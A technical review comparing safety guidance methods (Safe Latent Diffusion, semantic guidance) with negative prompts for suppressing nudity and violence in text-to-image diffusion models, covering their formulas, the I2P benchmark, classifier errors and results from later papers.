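# Suppressing inappropriate images in text-to-image models: safety guidance compared with negative prompts

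## How safety guidance and negative prompts steer an image

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on billions of captioned images from the web, which contains a lot of pornography, gore and abuse, so the models learn to produce that material too, sometimes for users who didn't ask for it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) gave the open model Stable Diffusion prompts made of a nationality and the word "body", and generated a hundred images for each of fifty countries. The prompt "Japanese body" contains nothing that a filter for rude words would catch, but it produced explicit nudity over 75% of the time, against an average of 35%.

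In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) reviewed the usual ways to suppress inappropriate images. A developer can filter the training data, but must then retrain the model from scratch for every new definition of "inappropriate". Unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it can no longer produce a given concept, takes less computation but also adapts poorly to differing definitions. Filters on prompts miss cases like the one above, and filters on finished images waste the computation used to generate the images they reject. The researchers therefore tested leaving the model unchanged and giving it a second text, alongside the prompt, that names what to avoid.

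Software can use that second text as a negative prompt, which most image generators already support, or for safety guidance. In this report, "safety guidance" refers to two methods from the same research group in Darmstadt: Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), released in 2022, and its more general successor, semantic guidance (SEGA), which was used in the 2023 comparison. Negative prompts, SLD and SEGA all make small changes to one line of arithmetic that runs at every step of generation.

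### Diffusion and classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model starts from random noise and typically takes about 50 steps to remove it, a little at a time. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the half-finished image. This prediction, the noise estimate, is a long list of numbers that depends on the image and the text given with it. During training, developers drop the caption from a fixed fraction of the examples, chosen at random, so the network also learns to make an estimate without text.

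Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022, exploits the gap between those two estimates. Write e₀ for the unconditioned estimate (no text) and eₚ for the estimate conditioned on the prompt. The model then works with

e = e₀ + s(eₚ − e₀)

where s is the guidance scale. The difference eₚ − e₀ is whatever the prompt adds to the model's default guess, and s multiplies it. At s = 1 the formula just returns eₚ. In practice people set s well above 1 (7.5 is a common default), which overshoots the prompt's own estimate and yields an image that follows the text more closely. Very high values bring visible artifacts.

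### What a negative prompt does to the formula

A negative prompt gets in through the empty slot. The software computes an estimate eₛ from the unwanted text and puts it where e₀ stood:

e = eₛ + s(eₚ − eₛ)

To see how hard this pushes, multiply out. The version with a negative prompt is s·eₚ − (s − 1)eₛ, and the ordinary version is s·eₚ − (s − 1)e₀. Subtract one from the other and the result is

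e = ordinary guidance − (s − 1)(eₛ − e₀)

A negative prompt is therefore ordinary guidance plus a push away from the unwanted text, with a weight of s − 1, where s is the guidance scale. At the common default of s = 7.5 that weight is 6.5, and at s = 1 the negative prompt has no effect. The only way to strengthen the suppression is to raise s, which also makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Brack and colleagues mean this when they write that the method offers "limited control".

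The push also applies to every component of the estimate. The difference eₛ − e₀ contains everything that distinguishes pictures matching the unwanted text from the model's default, including typical layouts, colours and poses, and the formula subtracts all of it. This is why users often complain that adding a negative prompt gives a different picture, when they wanted the same picture minus one thing. Schramowski and colleagues add the practical objection that if a service's operator uses the negative prompt for a safety text, users lose a tool they rely on for their own purposes.

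Negative prompting adds almost no computation, because the network makes two estimates per step with or without a negative prompt, whereas safety guidance needs a third.

### Safe Latent Diffusion, step by step

SLD keeps e₀ where it was and computes eₛ as an additional estimate. The unwanted text is a fixed list of twenty terms, running from hate and harassment through nudity and blood to weapons and cruelty, and whoever runs the model can edit it. A safety term γ then goes inside the bracket:

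e = e₀ + s(eₚ − e₀ − γ), with γ = μ(eₛ − e₀)

The direction eₛ − e₀ is the same one that a negative prompt subtracts. SLD introduces a factor, μ, which it calculates separately for each component by comparing the prompt's estimate, eₚ, with the unwanted text's estimate, eₛ. Where eₚ − eₛ is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and SLD leaves the component unchanged. Elsewhere, μ depends on the size of the difference multiplied by a safety scale, k.

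The published formula has a slip at this point. It gives the factor as max(1, k|eₚ − eₛ|), which can never fall below 1 and, with k in the thousands, could reach the thousands itself. Yet Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid artifacts, and that a larger k merely sets more of the values to 1. Only a minimum fits that description. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the public SLD pipeline, settles it by capping the factor at 1. The working rule is therefore

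μ = min(1, k|eₚ − eₛ|) where eₚ − eₛ < λ, and 0 elsewhere

With k at 1000, any difference larger than 0.001 already hits the cap, so in practice μ behaves almost like a switch. (One curiosity follows. A user who typed the safety text itself as the prompt would make eₚ equal to eₛ, and SLD would do nothing at all. Ordinary prompts differ from it by far more than 0.001.)

The threshold test is also odd in that it depends on the sign of the difference. If a component of eₚ is 0.5 and the same component of eₛ is 1, the difference is −0.5 and SLD acts. If the components are instead −0.5 and −1, the difference is +0.5 and SLD does nothing, although the prompt is just as close to the unwanted text. There is no obvious reason why negative differences should be the dangerous ones, so this looks more like an accident of the formula than a deliberate choice.

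SLD also uses a warm-up period and momentum to limit damage to the image. During warm-up, it computes γ but does not apply it, so the overall composition can form undisturbed. Momentum adds a fraction of the running average of past γ values to the current one, which speeds up changes that continue in the same direction. SLD starts building this average during warm-up. If the guidance before momentum is added stays constant, a momentum scale of 0.5 eventually doubles it.

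Schramowski and colleagues bundled these numbers into four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale k | Threshold λ | Momentum scale | Share of old average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

"Safe Latent Diffusion" reports that the Weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and that it may not remove nudity from an oil painting. Medium tends to cover a naked figure with something like a bikini, while Strong and Max add progressively more clothing. The MindSpore port uses Medium by default.

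At its Max setting, safety guidance works much like a negative prompt. With a threshold of 1.0 almost every component passes the test, a k of 5000 puts almost every factor at the cap, and there is no warm-up, so Max amounts to ordinary guidance minus s(eₛ − e₀), plus momentum. A negative prompt subtracts (s − 1)(eₛ − e₀). This similarity explains why Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes a picture about as much as a negative prompt does.

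### Semantic guidance

*SEGA* (2023) presents semantic guidance as a general editing tool, able to add glasses to a face or turn a photograph into a drawing as well as take things away. The Darmstadt group conceded there that SLD was complex and that its settings could be better formulated. For suppression, the new formula is

e = e₀ + s(eₚ − e₀) − μ(eₛ − e₀)

The safety term is now outside the bracket, so s no longer multiplies it. The factor μ equals SEGA's own scale, g, on the components where eₛ − e₀ is largest in absolute size, and zero on the rest. A percentile threshold sets how many components are included, so a threshold of 0.95 selects the top 5%. Using absolute sizes also avoids SLD's problem with signs. SEGA keeps SLD's warm-up and momentum.

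In experiments, the group found that the top 1 to 5% of components were enough for most edits. When they asked for glasses, the selected components lay in the part of the image where the glasses then appeared. Changing the style of a whole picture took 10 to 20%. A scale of 3 or 4 was enough for delicate changes, and values above 20 often did no visible harm. Several unwanted concepts can each have their own term with separate settings, whereas a negative prompt has to combine them in one text.

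SEGA's formula is identical to the negative prompt's when the threshold is zero, there is no warm-up or momentum, and g = s − 1, so negative prompting is a special case of SEGA.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a noise estimate has only two components, the first for the scene and the second for nudity. (A real estimate has thousands, and none has such a clear meaning.) Let e₀ = (0, 0). The prompt asks for a scene but also brings in some nudity, so eₚ = (1, 0.5). The unwanted text is mostly about nudity but also relates slightly to the scene, so eₛ = (0.1, 1). The guidance scale is 7.5.

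| Method | Scene | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Negative prompt | 6.85 | −2.75 |
| SEGA, g = 6.5, second component only | 7.5 | −2.75 |
| SLD Medium, after warm-up, without momentum | 7.5 | −3.75 |
| SLD Max, without momentum | 6.75 | −3.75 |

Ordinary guidance amplifies both the scene and the nudity. The negative prompt reverses the nudity but also weakens the scene. SEGA reverses the nudity by the same amount and leaves the scene unchanged, because its threshold excludes the first component, which represents the scene. SLD Medium also leaves the scene unchanged, but for a different reason. In that component, the prompt's value exceeds that of the unwanted text by 0.9, far above the threshold. SLD Max has a threshold of 1.0, which is above that difference, so it also alters the scene and gives a result close to the negative prompt's.

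SEGA's independence from s also has a drawback. If the guidance scale rises to 15 while SEGA's scale stays at 6.5, the nudity component becomes +1.0, because the prompt's contribution doubles while SEGA's push against it stays the same. The negative prompt gives −6.5 at that guidance scale because its weight rises with s. Someone who uses SEGA for safety has to set its scale with the guidance scale in mind, and a user who can change only one of them may accidentally undo the protection.

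A percentile threshold also selects a fixed share of components whether or not the image is becoming objectionable. On a harmless landscape, the differences and the resulting push are presumably small, but the guidance never switches off, which is one reason researchers later developed adaptive versions of negative guidance.

*SEGA* claims precision but compares its method directly with negative prompts only in a figure of example images. Its user study compared SEGA with three other editing methods and left out negative prompting. When SEGA was used to remove attributes such as a beard or a smile from generated faces, crowdworkers judged that it had succeeded in 92% of the cases on which a majority agreed. The success rate for removing objects from whole scenes was only 30%, partly because the methods often reduced an object without removing it completely. That may be tolerable for editing,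 but for safety it matters a good deal whether "less nudity" counts as a success, which depends on who or what judges the images. In the 2023 comparison, Brack and colleagues gave both methods the same unwanted text and tuned SEGA by hand until it altered images about as much as SLD's Strong setting.

### When a negative prompt takes hold

The formulas work the same way at every step, apart from warm-up, but an image's layout forms early and its details come later. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how this order affects negative prompts in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps per image.

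Ban and colleagues examined the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a text affects each region of the picture. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt for a portrait, its map settled on the woman's head within the first four steps. When the same word was the negative prompt, its map did not settle on her face until the eighth. They attribute the delay to how guidance works: the network makes a separate estimate for each prompt from the same noisy image, and the two are combined only by subtraction. The negative prompt therefore cannot act on the face until the ordinary prompt has produced something like one.

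Researchers measured when negative prompts take effect by dividing the strength of the negative word's attention map by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, over ten prompt pairs with ten random seeds each. For nouns, the ratio peaked around step 5. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off near step 10, once there was an object for the adjective to describe. Ten pairs is a small sample, and an attention map is only indirect evidence of what ends up in the picture, but a second experiment varied the step at which the negative prompt was introduced. A negative prompt took roughly ten steps to remove an object when introduced at the first step, and about four when introduced at the sixth. After step 11 it no longer worked, presumably because the shapes were by then fixed.

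A negative prompt that stops early can add the object it was meant to remove. In one case, the model drew a portrait without glasses when it had no negative prompt, but with glasses when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. On their account, subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from an almost blank image still leaves a glasses-shaped pattern, which the ordinary estimate then starts to develop into an object. They checked this on five prompt pairs and found that the ordinary estimate shifted towards the object when the negative prompt was present. Because estimates at neighbouring steps are very similar, the shift continues after the negative prompt stops, when nothing is left to cancel it.

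Safety guidance does not run into this directly, because it starts late and continues to the end. But the study does support the reasoning behind warm-up. A push in the first few steps mostly disturbs the layout, since there is no object yet to remove. SLD's settings look sensible given this finding. Rescaled from 30 steps to 50, the peak for nouns falls around step 8, between the starting points of Strong (7) and Medium (10), and the point of no return falls around step 18, a little after Weak begins at 15. Schramowski and colleagues allow a warm-up of up to half the steps, and 25 would be too late by this measure. The conversion is rough, because the model versions differ and steps do not remove noise at an even rate. Ban and colleagues also tested objects such as glasses and potted plants, not nudity or violence.

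Delaying a negative prompt can preserve more of the original picture, but it can also make the prompt less effective at removing the unwanted object. Ban and colleagues ran a larger test on a thousand prompts from each of six datasets, with five seeds per prompt, comparing a negative prompt applied only in steps 5 to 15 with one applied throughout. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-interpreting model, judged the restricted version closer to the original picture in 83% of cases. But the restricted version removed the object only 54% of the time, against 63% for the full-length version. (The caption of their table reverses these two columns, but the 85% ratio they report fits only this reading.) Someone retouching a picture may accept less reliable removal to preserve the rest of the image. An operator who wants to keep nudity away from children would probably rather lose the composition, and SLD's Max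 setting suits that preference because it has no warm-up.

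## The 2023 comparison on eleven models

Brack and colleagues compared SEGA with negative prompts on a benchmark the Darmstadt group had built to test SLD, and scored the images with the same two automatic classifiers. The classifiers make a lot of mistakes, so understanding the benchmark and the scoring helps in interpreting the results.

### The benchmark and its two metrics

Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) contains 4,703 prompts that users typed into Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them from Lexica, a searchable gallery of generated images and their prompts. They defined seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and described them with 26 keywords such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "theft". For each keyword, they took the prompts behind the top 250 images.

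Lexica's search compares the keyword with the picture, so an innocently worded prompt could enter the benchmark because of the image Stable Diffusion had generated from it. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. I2P therefore measures behaviour on prompts that had already produced inappropriate images, or come close to doing so, in one particular model. A score of 0.38 provides little evidence of how often a model's ordinary users see such images, and Brack and colleagues concede that the prompts may not generalise to other users and models.

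An image counts as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flags it. Q16 detects a wide range of objectionable content. Its developers trained it on photographs that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), and it flags images similar to those with an average rating below 2.5. Those photographs include almost no nudity, so Schramowski and colleagues added NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and counted only its detections of exposed genitalia.

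The inappropriate probability is the share of all generated images that the classifiers flag. Expected maximum inappropriateness is the expected share of flagged images for the worst prompt in a session. Researchers draw 25 prompts at random from the benchmark, calculate the share of flagged images for each, and keep the highest share. They repeat the draw many times and average the results.

### SLD against a negative prompt

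Schramowski and colleagues had already used I2P to compare SLD with a negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifiers flagged 39% of the images without mitigation and 18% with a negative prompt. With SLD, they flagged 29% at the Weak setting, 19% at Medium, 13% at Strong and 9% at Max.

The researchers' conclusion that negative prompts suppress inappropriate content less well than SLD holds only for SLD's Strong and Max settings. Medium roughly tied with the negative prompt, and Weak did far worse. Compared with Medium, the negative prompt was ahead by one or two percentage points on hate, harassment, sexual content and shocking images, level on self-harm and illegal activity, and one point behind on violence.

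### Results on eleven models

The 2023 comparison replaced SLD with SEGA and covered eleven models in four groups:

- four official versions of Stable Diffusion (SD): 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1
- three popular fine-tuned versions: Dreamlike Photoreal, Epic Diffusion and Cutesexyrobutts, whose makers aimed it at sexualised images
- two models that attach a different text encoder to Stable Diffusion: AltDiffusion and MultiFusion
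- two separate architectures: Paella, which works on a compressed code for the image, and DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels

Nine of the eleven are Stable Diffusion or descend from it, so they are not eleven independent tests.

Each model generated ten images per prompt under each of three conditions (no mitigation, SEGA, and a negative prompt), for a total of 1,551,990 images. Both methods used the same twenty unwanted terms. Fourteen of these are also keywords that Schramowski and colleagues used to collect I2P, so both methods had an unusually good description of what to avoid. The overlap gives neither method an obvious advantage, but both would probably do worse on content not covered by the list.

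The table gives the results over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Probability: no mitigation | SEGA | Negative prompt | Expected maximum: no mitigation | SEGA | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SD 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
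| Dreamlike Photoreal | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Epic Diffusion | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| AltDiffusion | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MultiFusion | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Paella | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

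Brack and colleagues give no averages, but the unweighted mean probability of an inappropriate image across the eleven models is about 0.39 without mitigation, 0.13 with SEGA and 0.18 with a negative prompt. SEGA therefore reduces flagged images by roughly two thirds, and a negative prompt reduces them by a little over half. SEGA has a lower probability than the negative prompt on ten models and ties with it on AltDiffusion. On the sexual prompts alone, SEGA's probability is lower on all eleven.

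Much of the gap comes from two models, Cutesexyrobutts and Paella, on which SEGA is 12 and 13 percentage points ahead. It is never more than 5 points ahead on the others. Without those two models, the means are 0.11 for SEGA and 0.14 for negative prompts. A gap of that size is not plausibly due to chance, because each figure is based on 47,030 images. Even if the ten images from one prompt counted as a single observation, the standard error would be about half a percentage point. Paella's high scores are harder to explain, since its developers trained it on the same large web dataset as most of the others. Brack and colleagues call the result surprising.

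The expected maximum falls much less than the probability. On SD 1.4, SEGA cuts the probability from 0.38 to 0.12, but someone who tries 25 of these prompts should still expect the worst one to produce a batch with 69% of its images flagged. If every image had the same independent 12% chance of being flagged, the expected maximum would be about 35%. The remaining failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts. Brack and colleagues also conclude that a few outlier prompts keep producing flagged images whatever the mitigation. This is worse for an operator than failures spread evenly across prompts, because a user who finds such a prompt can reuse it.

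The metric also exaggerates the problem somewhat. If Q16 keeps flagging harmless pictures from one prompt, perhaps because they are gloomy, that prompt counts as an outlier too. When Schramowski and colleagues drew 200 prompts at a time with SLD at Max, the expected maximum was at most 50% for sexual prompts but almost 100% for shocking ones. They attributed this largely to Q16's false positives and questioned whether the metric suits large draws.

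### Whether the contest was fair

Brack and colleagues ran negative prompts with each model's default implementation but tuned SEGA to match SLD's Strong setting. This is why SEGA's score of 0.12 on SD 1.4 is close to Strong's earlier 0.13.

The researchers tuned SEGA to match Strong, which had already beaten a negative prompt in the earlier test. If they had tuned it to match Medium, it would probably have scored near 0.19 on SD 1.4, about the same as the negative prompt or slightly worse. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects their choice of target.

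That choice is defensible if SEGA at this strength still changes pictures less than a negative prompt does. Since it also suppresses more, nobody would then have a reason to turn it down to Medium. Brack and colleagues say that SEGA needs only minimal adjustments while negative prompts make stronger changes. They support this with example images made from two prompts on the eleven models, but they did not measure image quality or how far either method moved the images from the originals. The examples are what one would expect from the two formulas, but two prompts out of 4,703 can't establish how much either method changes or degrades images on average.

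The comparison also didn't test either method at its best. It used neither a higher guidance scale to strengthen the negative prompt nor wording chosen to suit it. It applied SEGA to all twenty terms as one concept, although SEGA can handle them separately. A more informative test would run both methods at several strengths and plot the share of flagged images against the change to the picture. If one curve lay below the other throughout, the result would not depend on the choice of setting.

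In the 2023 comparison, SEGA at a strong setting left fewer flagged images than default negative prompts on nearly every model tested, with both methods using the same list of terms. This does not show that SEGA is better in general, but it is useful to know because most people use the defaults.

### How far to trust the classifiers

Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 is "rather conservative" and flags some unobjectionable images. They assumed that most of the images still flagged with SLD at Max were harmless, so they estimated their scoring's false-positive rate at roughly the overall rate for that setting, 0.09.

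This matters a great deal because many of SEGA's scores are between 0.09 and 0.12. Suppose the classifiers flag 9% of all harmless images and catch every inappropriate one. The true averages would then be about 0.33 without mitigation, 0.04 with SEGA and 0.09 with a negative prompt. SEGA would let through less than half as many inappropriate images as the negative prompt, a larger lead than in the raw figures.

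That correction can't be right in general, though, because MultiFusion scored below the supposed floor, with 0.04 using SEGA and 0.06 using a negative prompt. The false-positive rate must vary with what the pictures show and how they look. SLD's results at Max also suggest this, with 0.06 for sexual prompts and 0.14 for violent ones, although some of that difference may be real violence that SLD failed to remove.

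An abandoned first attempt at the benchmark also suggests that the classifiers over-flagged images. Before collecting I2P, Schramowski and colleagues tried a set of toxic prompts written for language models. Stable Diffusion often produced only jumbled letters from these prompts, yet the classifiers flagged 40% of the images, about the same share as on I2P. Some of the lettering may have been offensive, but 40% seems too high for such images.

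The classifiers also miss some unsafe images. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 images by hand and tested eight classifiers on them. Half the images were real and half came from Lexica, which makes the test unusually relevant to I2P. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught (1 is perfect).

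| Classifier and category | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16, hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16, harassment | 0.517 | 0.416 |
| Q16, illegal activity | 0.681 | 0.497 |
| Q16, self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Q16, shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |

Q16 does better on AI-generated images than on real ones for self-harm and shocking content, and worse for the other four categories. Some of these differences may come from different proportions of unsafe images in the samples, which affect F1 scores. Q16 and NudeNet together scored 0.665 over the categories they cover. In the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, counting real and generated images together.

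The human labels are an imperfect standard. Three of the researchers assigned them and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Qu and colleagues noticed that unsafe images in an artistic style often escaped the classifiers. To check, they used Stable Diffusion to turn photographs that the classifiers had caught into oil paintings, strengthening the style each time. After they discarded versions in which the content had changed, 17 originals remained. Detection generally fell as the style grew stronger. The test was small, but it suggests that a mitigation method that made images more painterly would score better even if their content were no milder.

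Scoring errors are most worrying when they depend on what a method does to the picture, because errors that affect both methods equally would not change which one wins. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) examined one such error in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They scored the same outputs with Q16 or NudeNet and then with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that interprets images, which sorted each one into "safe", "partial", "full" (a clear violation) or "not relevant". They warn that a method can push images so hard that they collapse into noise, which NudeNet then classifies as safe because it finds no human features.

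The most striking case is SLD at its Max setting on the 60 self-harm prompts from I2P that Q16 scored as most toxic. Q16 flagged only 13.3% of the images, the lowest rate of any method tested. But Qwen3-VL-8B classified 86.7% of them as "not relevant" and only 5% as "safe" or "partial".

The "not relevant" label also covers clear pictures that have nothing to do with self-harm, such as an empty landscape. On safety alone, SLD did well here, reducing "full" violations from 55% of images to 8.3%. The method that Kil and colleagues propose in the same paper left 28.3% but kept far more pictures on the subject, so it does better than SLD on their preferred measure and much worse on Q16's. The researchers acknowledge that a difference in ranking does not show which evaluator is right about a given image. Their evaluator is also strict, and a majority of human annotators agreed on only 32 of 85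 images that it called "full" violations. Overall, it matched the human majority 82.6% of the time, with "safe" and "partial" counted as one label.

In the 2023 comparison, a method could get a low score by producing clean pictures, unrelated pictures or ruined ones, because Brack and colleagues counted all three alike. Their examples show recognisable pictures from both methods, so it is unlikely that either method ruined most of its pictures. Unrelated pictures are more of a concern. If negative prompts change images more than SEGA does, as the researchers believe, they should also drift off the subject more often, which would make their scores look better than they should. This error would understate SEGA's lead, so it cannot explain it.

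### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Since 2023, I2P has become a standard test, and papers often quote one another's scores. Yet even the Darmstadt group's own scores differ between its papers. On the sexual prompts, SD 1.4 without mitigation scored 0.35 in the SLD paper and 0.29 in the 2023 comparison, under nominally the same protocol. This 6-percentage-point difference is larger than SEGA's lead over negative prompts on most of the models.

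The choice of prompts can matter more. Kil and colleagues tested only the 60 highest-scoring prompts in each category, and Q16 flagged 71.7% of the images SD 1.4 generated from the violence prompts without mitigation. Schramowski and colleagues had reported 43% for the same model on all the violence prompts.

Definitions of nudity differ too. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) tested a newer open model, Flux.1 [schnell], and reported that 50.7% of its images for the sexual prompts were inappropriate. This figure is not directly comparable with the 29% for SD 1.4, because Brack and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Konovalova and colleagues counted nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach would count as inappropriate. In a separate count over the benchmark, NudeNet made 612 detections in the unmitigated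 model's images, and 412 of them were of feet, armpits, bellies, buttocks or anuses.

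## Later tests of which method works better

At least one independent group has repeated the comparison between SEGA and a negative prompt. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) of Seoul National University ran both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with all four SLD settings, as baselines for their own method. They had no obvious stake in which of the older methods performed best.

Yu and Moon used I2P and three sets of prompts that other researchers had written to defeat safeguards: Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiff. They scored the images with four classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, and averaged the four rates. Averaging gives lower numbers than the method used in the 2023 comparison, which counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. They also measured how much each method changed the picture, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero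 for identical images.

| Method | I2P: unsafe | I2P: change to picture | Ring-A-Bell: unsafe | MMA-Diffusion: unsafe | UnlearnDiff: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 25.2% | – | 78.5% | 67.3% | 27.2% |
| Negative prompt | 14.7% | 0.45 | 72.7% | 57.5% | 19.8% |
| SEGA | 13.9% | 0.32 | 61.3% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
| SLD Weak | 19.5% | 0.17 | 74.7% | 64.0% | 23.4% |
| SLD Medium | 15.3% | 0.34 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 18.8% |
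| SLD Strong | 11.6% | 0.45 | 52.7% | 52.2% | 15.5% |
| SLD Max | 10.0% | 0.56 | 33.8% | 41.9% | 13.4% |

SEGA still does better than negative prompting on I2P, but by less than one percentage point, compared with four for the same model in 2023. The lead probably shrank because SEGA was applied more weakly. Brack and colleagues had tuned it to match SLD's Strong setting, whereas Yu and Moon left every method at its defaults, and their SEGA changed pictures about as much as SLD Medium. At that strength, SEGA suppresses about as much inappropriate content as a negative prompt does.

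But it changes the picture considerably less (0.32 against 0.45). Brack and colleagues believed this in 2023 but had only example images to support it. SLD Strong changed I2P pictures exactly as much as the negative prompt did and let through fewer unsafe ones. These results are decent evidence for safety guidance on ordinary prompts, but they cover only one model, and Yu and Moon don't give the wording of their negative prompt.

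*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM; Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger benchmark, but it doesn't show which method works better because it tested neither SEGA nor negative prompts. It compared 26 models on twelve aspects, counting each SLD setting as a separate model. For toxicity, it used I2P and reported win rates, meaning the chance that a model beats another one picked at random. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0. SLD's score rose with its strength, from 0.08 at Weak to 0.20 at Medium, 0.32 at Strong and 0.40 at Max, but even Max did worse than most of the other models. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.88 without safety guidance, although Brack and colleagues had found it barely better than version 1.4. HEIM's detectors mostly cover nudity and similar material, which may explain the disagreement.

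### A contrary result on hostile prompts

The main evidence against safety guidance comes from *Concept Removal Guidance*, an ICML paper by Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026). They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on hostile prompts meant to produce nudity, including a fourth set called P4D, and used NudeNet alone to decide which images were unsafe. They also generated images from 1,000 harmless captions and reported two quality scores. The CLIP score rates how well an image matches its text (higher is better), and FID is a distance between two sets of images (lower is better).

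| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.854 | 0.926 | 0.655 | 0.949 | 31.10 | – |
| SLD Medium | 0.907 | 0.956 | 0.683 | 0.945 | 30.83 | 57.09 |
| SLD Strong | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.585 | 0.913 | 30.11 | 58.49 |
| SLD Max | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.507 | 0.885 | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| Negative prompt | 0.338 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 30.49 | 51.74 |

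The negative prompt does much better on every set, and its quality scores are also better than SLD Max's. But Yu and Moon found the reverse on Ring-A-Bell, where 34% of images were unsafe with SLD Max and 73% with a negative prompt. Differences in scoring can't plausibly explain such a large reversal.

When SLD Max does far worse than a negative prompt, the formulas offer a better explanation, which is that the two methods probably had different unwanted texts. SLD Max works almost like a negative prompt with a slightly larger weight, and its momentum can then double the push away from the unwanted text. Given the same text, it should suppress at least as strongly as a negative prompt, as it does in Yu and Moon's results.

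Choi and colleagues' negative prompt consisted of seven terms, all sexual, such as "pornography" and "naked". They don't say which list they gave SLD, but it was probably the default, which has twenty terms. Only two of those, "sexual" and "nudity", describe what this test measured, and the rest concern things like theft, weapons and blood. In a separate experiment, they gave their own seven terms to two other methods, and both methods did better with these terms than with their original lists. One was SAFREE, which filters unsafe meaning out of the encoded prompt. Its score on P4D fell from 0.529 to 0.423. They don't report trying this with SLD.

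The exact choice of sexual terms seems to matter little. Choi and colleagues asked Grok, a chatbot, for eight words related to nudity, and these worked as well as their own list (0.331 on P4D). Keeping the text to one subject may matter more, but they didn't test this by using SLD's twenty terms as a negative prompt.

Choi and colleagues also don't report how strong their negative prompt was. The standard negative prompt has a weight of s − 1, but they define theirs with a weight that the experimenter can set freely. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025), an earlier workshop paper that shares an author, indicates that this choice matters a great deal. On P4D, a negative prompt left 29.8% of images unsafe at a strength of 7.5, 5.3% at 15 and none at 20, while the CLIP score fell from 0.313 to 0.277 (the paper uses a scale a hundred times smaller).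 An experimenter who can choose the strength can therefore reach almost any safety score by accepting a lower CLIP score.

Choi and colleagues did not test SEGA, and SLD's failure does not carry over to it. SLD caps its factor at 1, while SEGA's scale has no such cap. Yu and Moon argue that the cap leaves SLD too weak for very unsafe prompts, even at its Max setting.

SLD's scores on hostile prompts also vary a lot between studies. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, applied four known attacks to I2P prompts and found that SLD Max cut the share of unsafe images from 0.49 to 0.20 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports a drop from 0.797 to 0.481 on Ring-A-Bell, but only from 0.962 to 0.881 on MMA-Diffusion. The MMA-Diffusion result is close to Choi and colleagues' figure.

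The contrary result shows that an operator who cares mainly about nudity and expects deliberate attacks can do much better with a short, specific negative prompt than with SLD at its default settings. It doesn't refute the 2023 comparison, which used ordinary users' prompts and gave both methods the same text.

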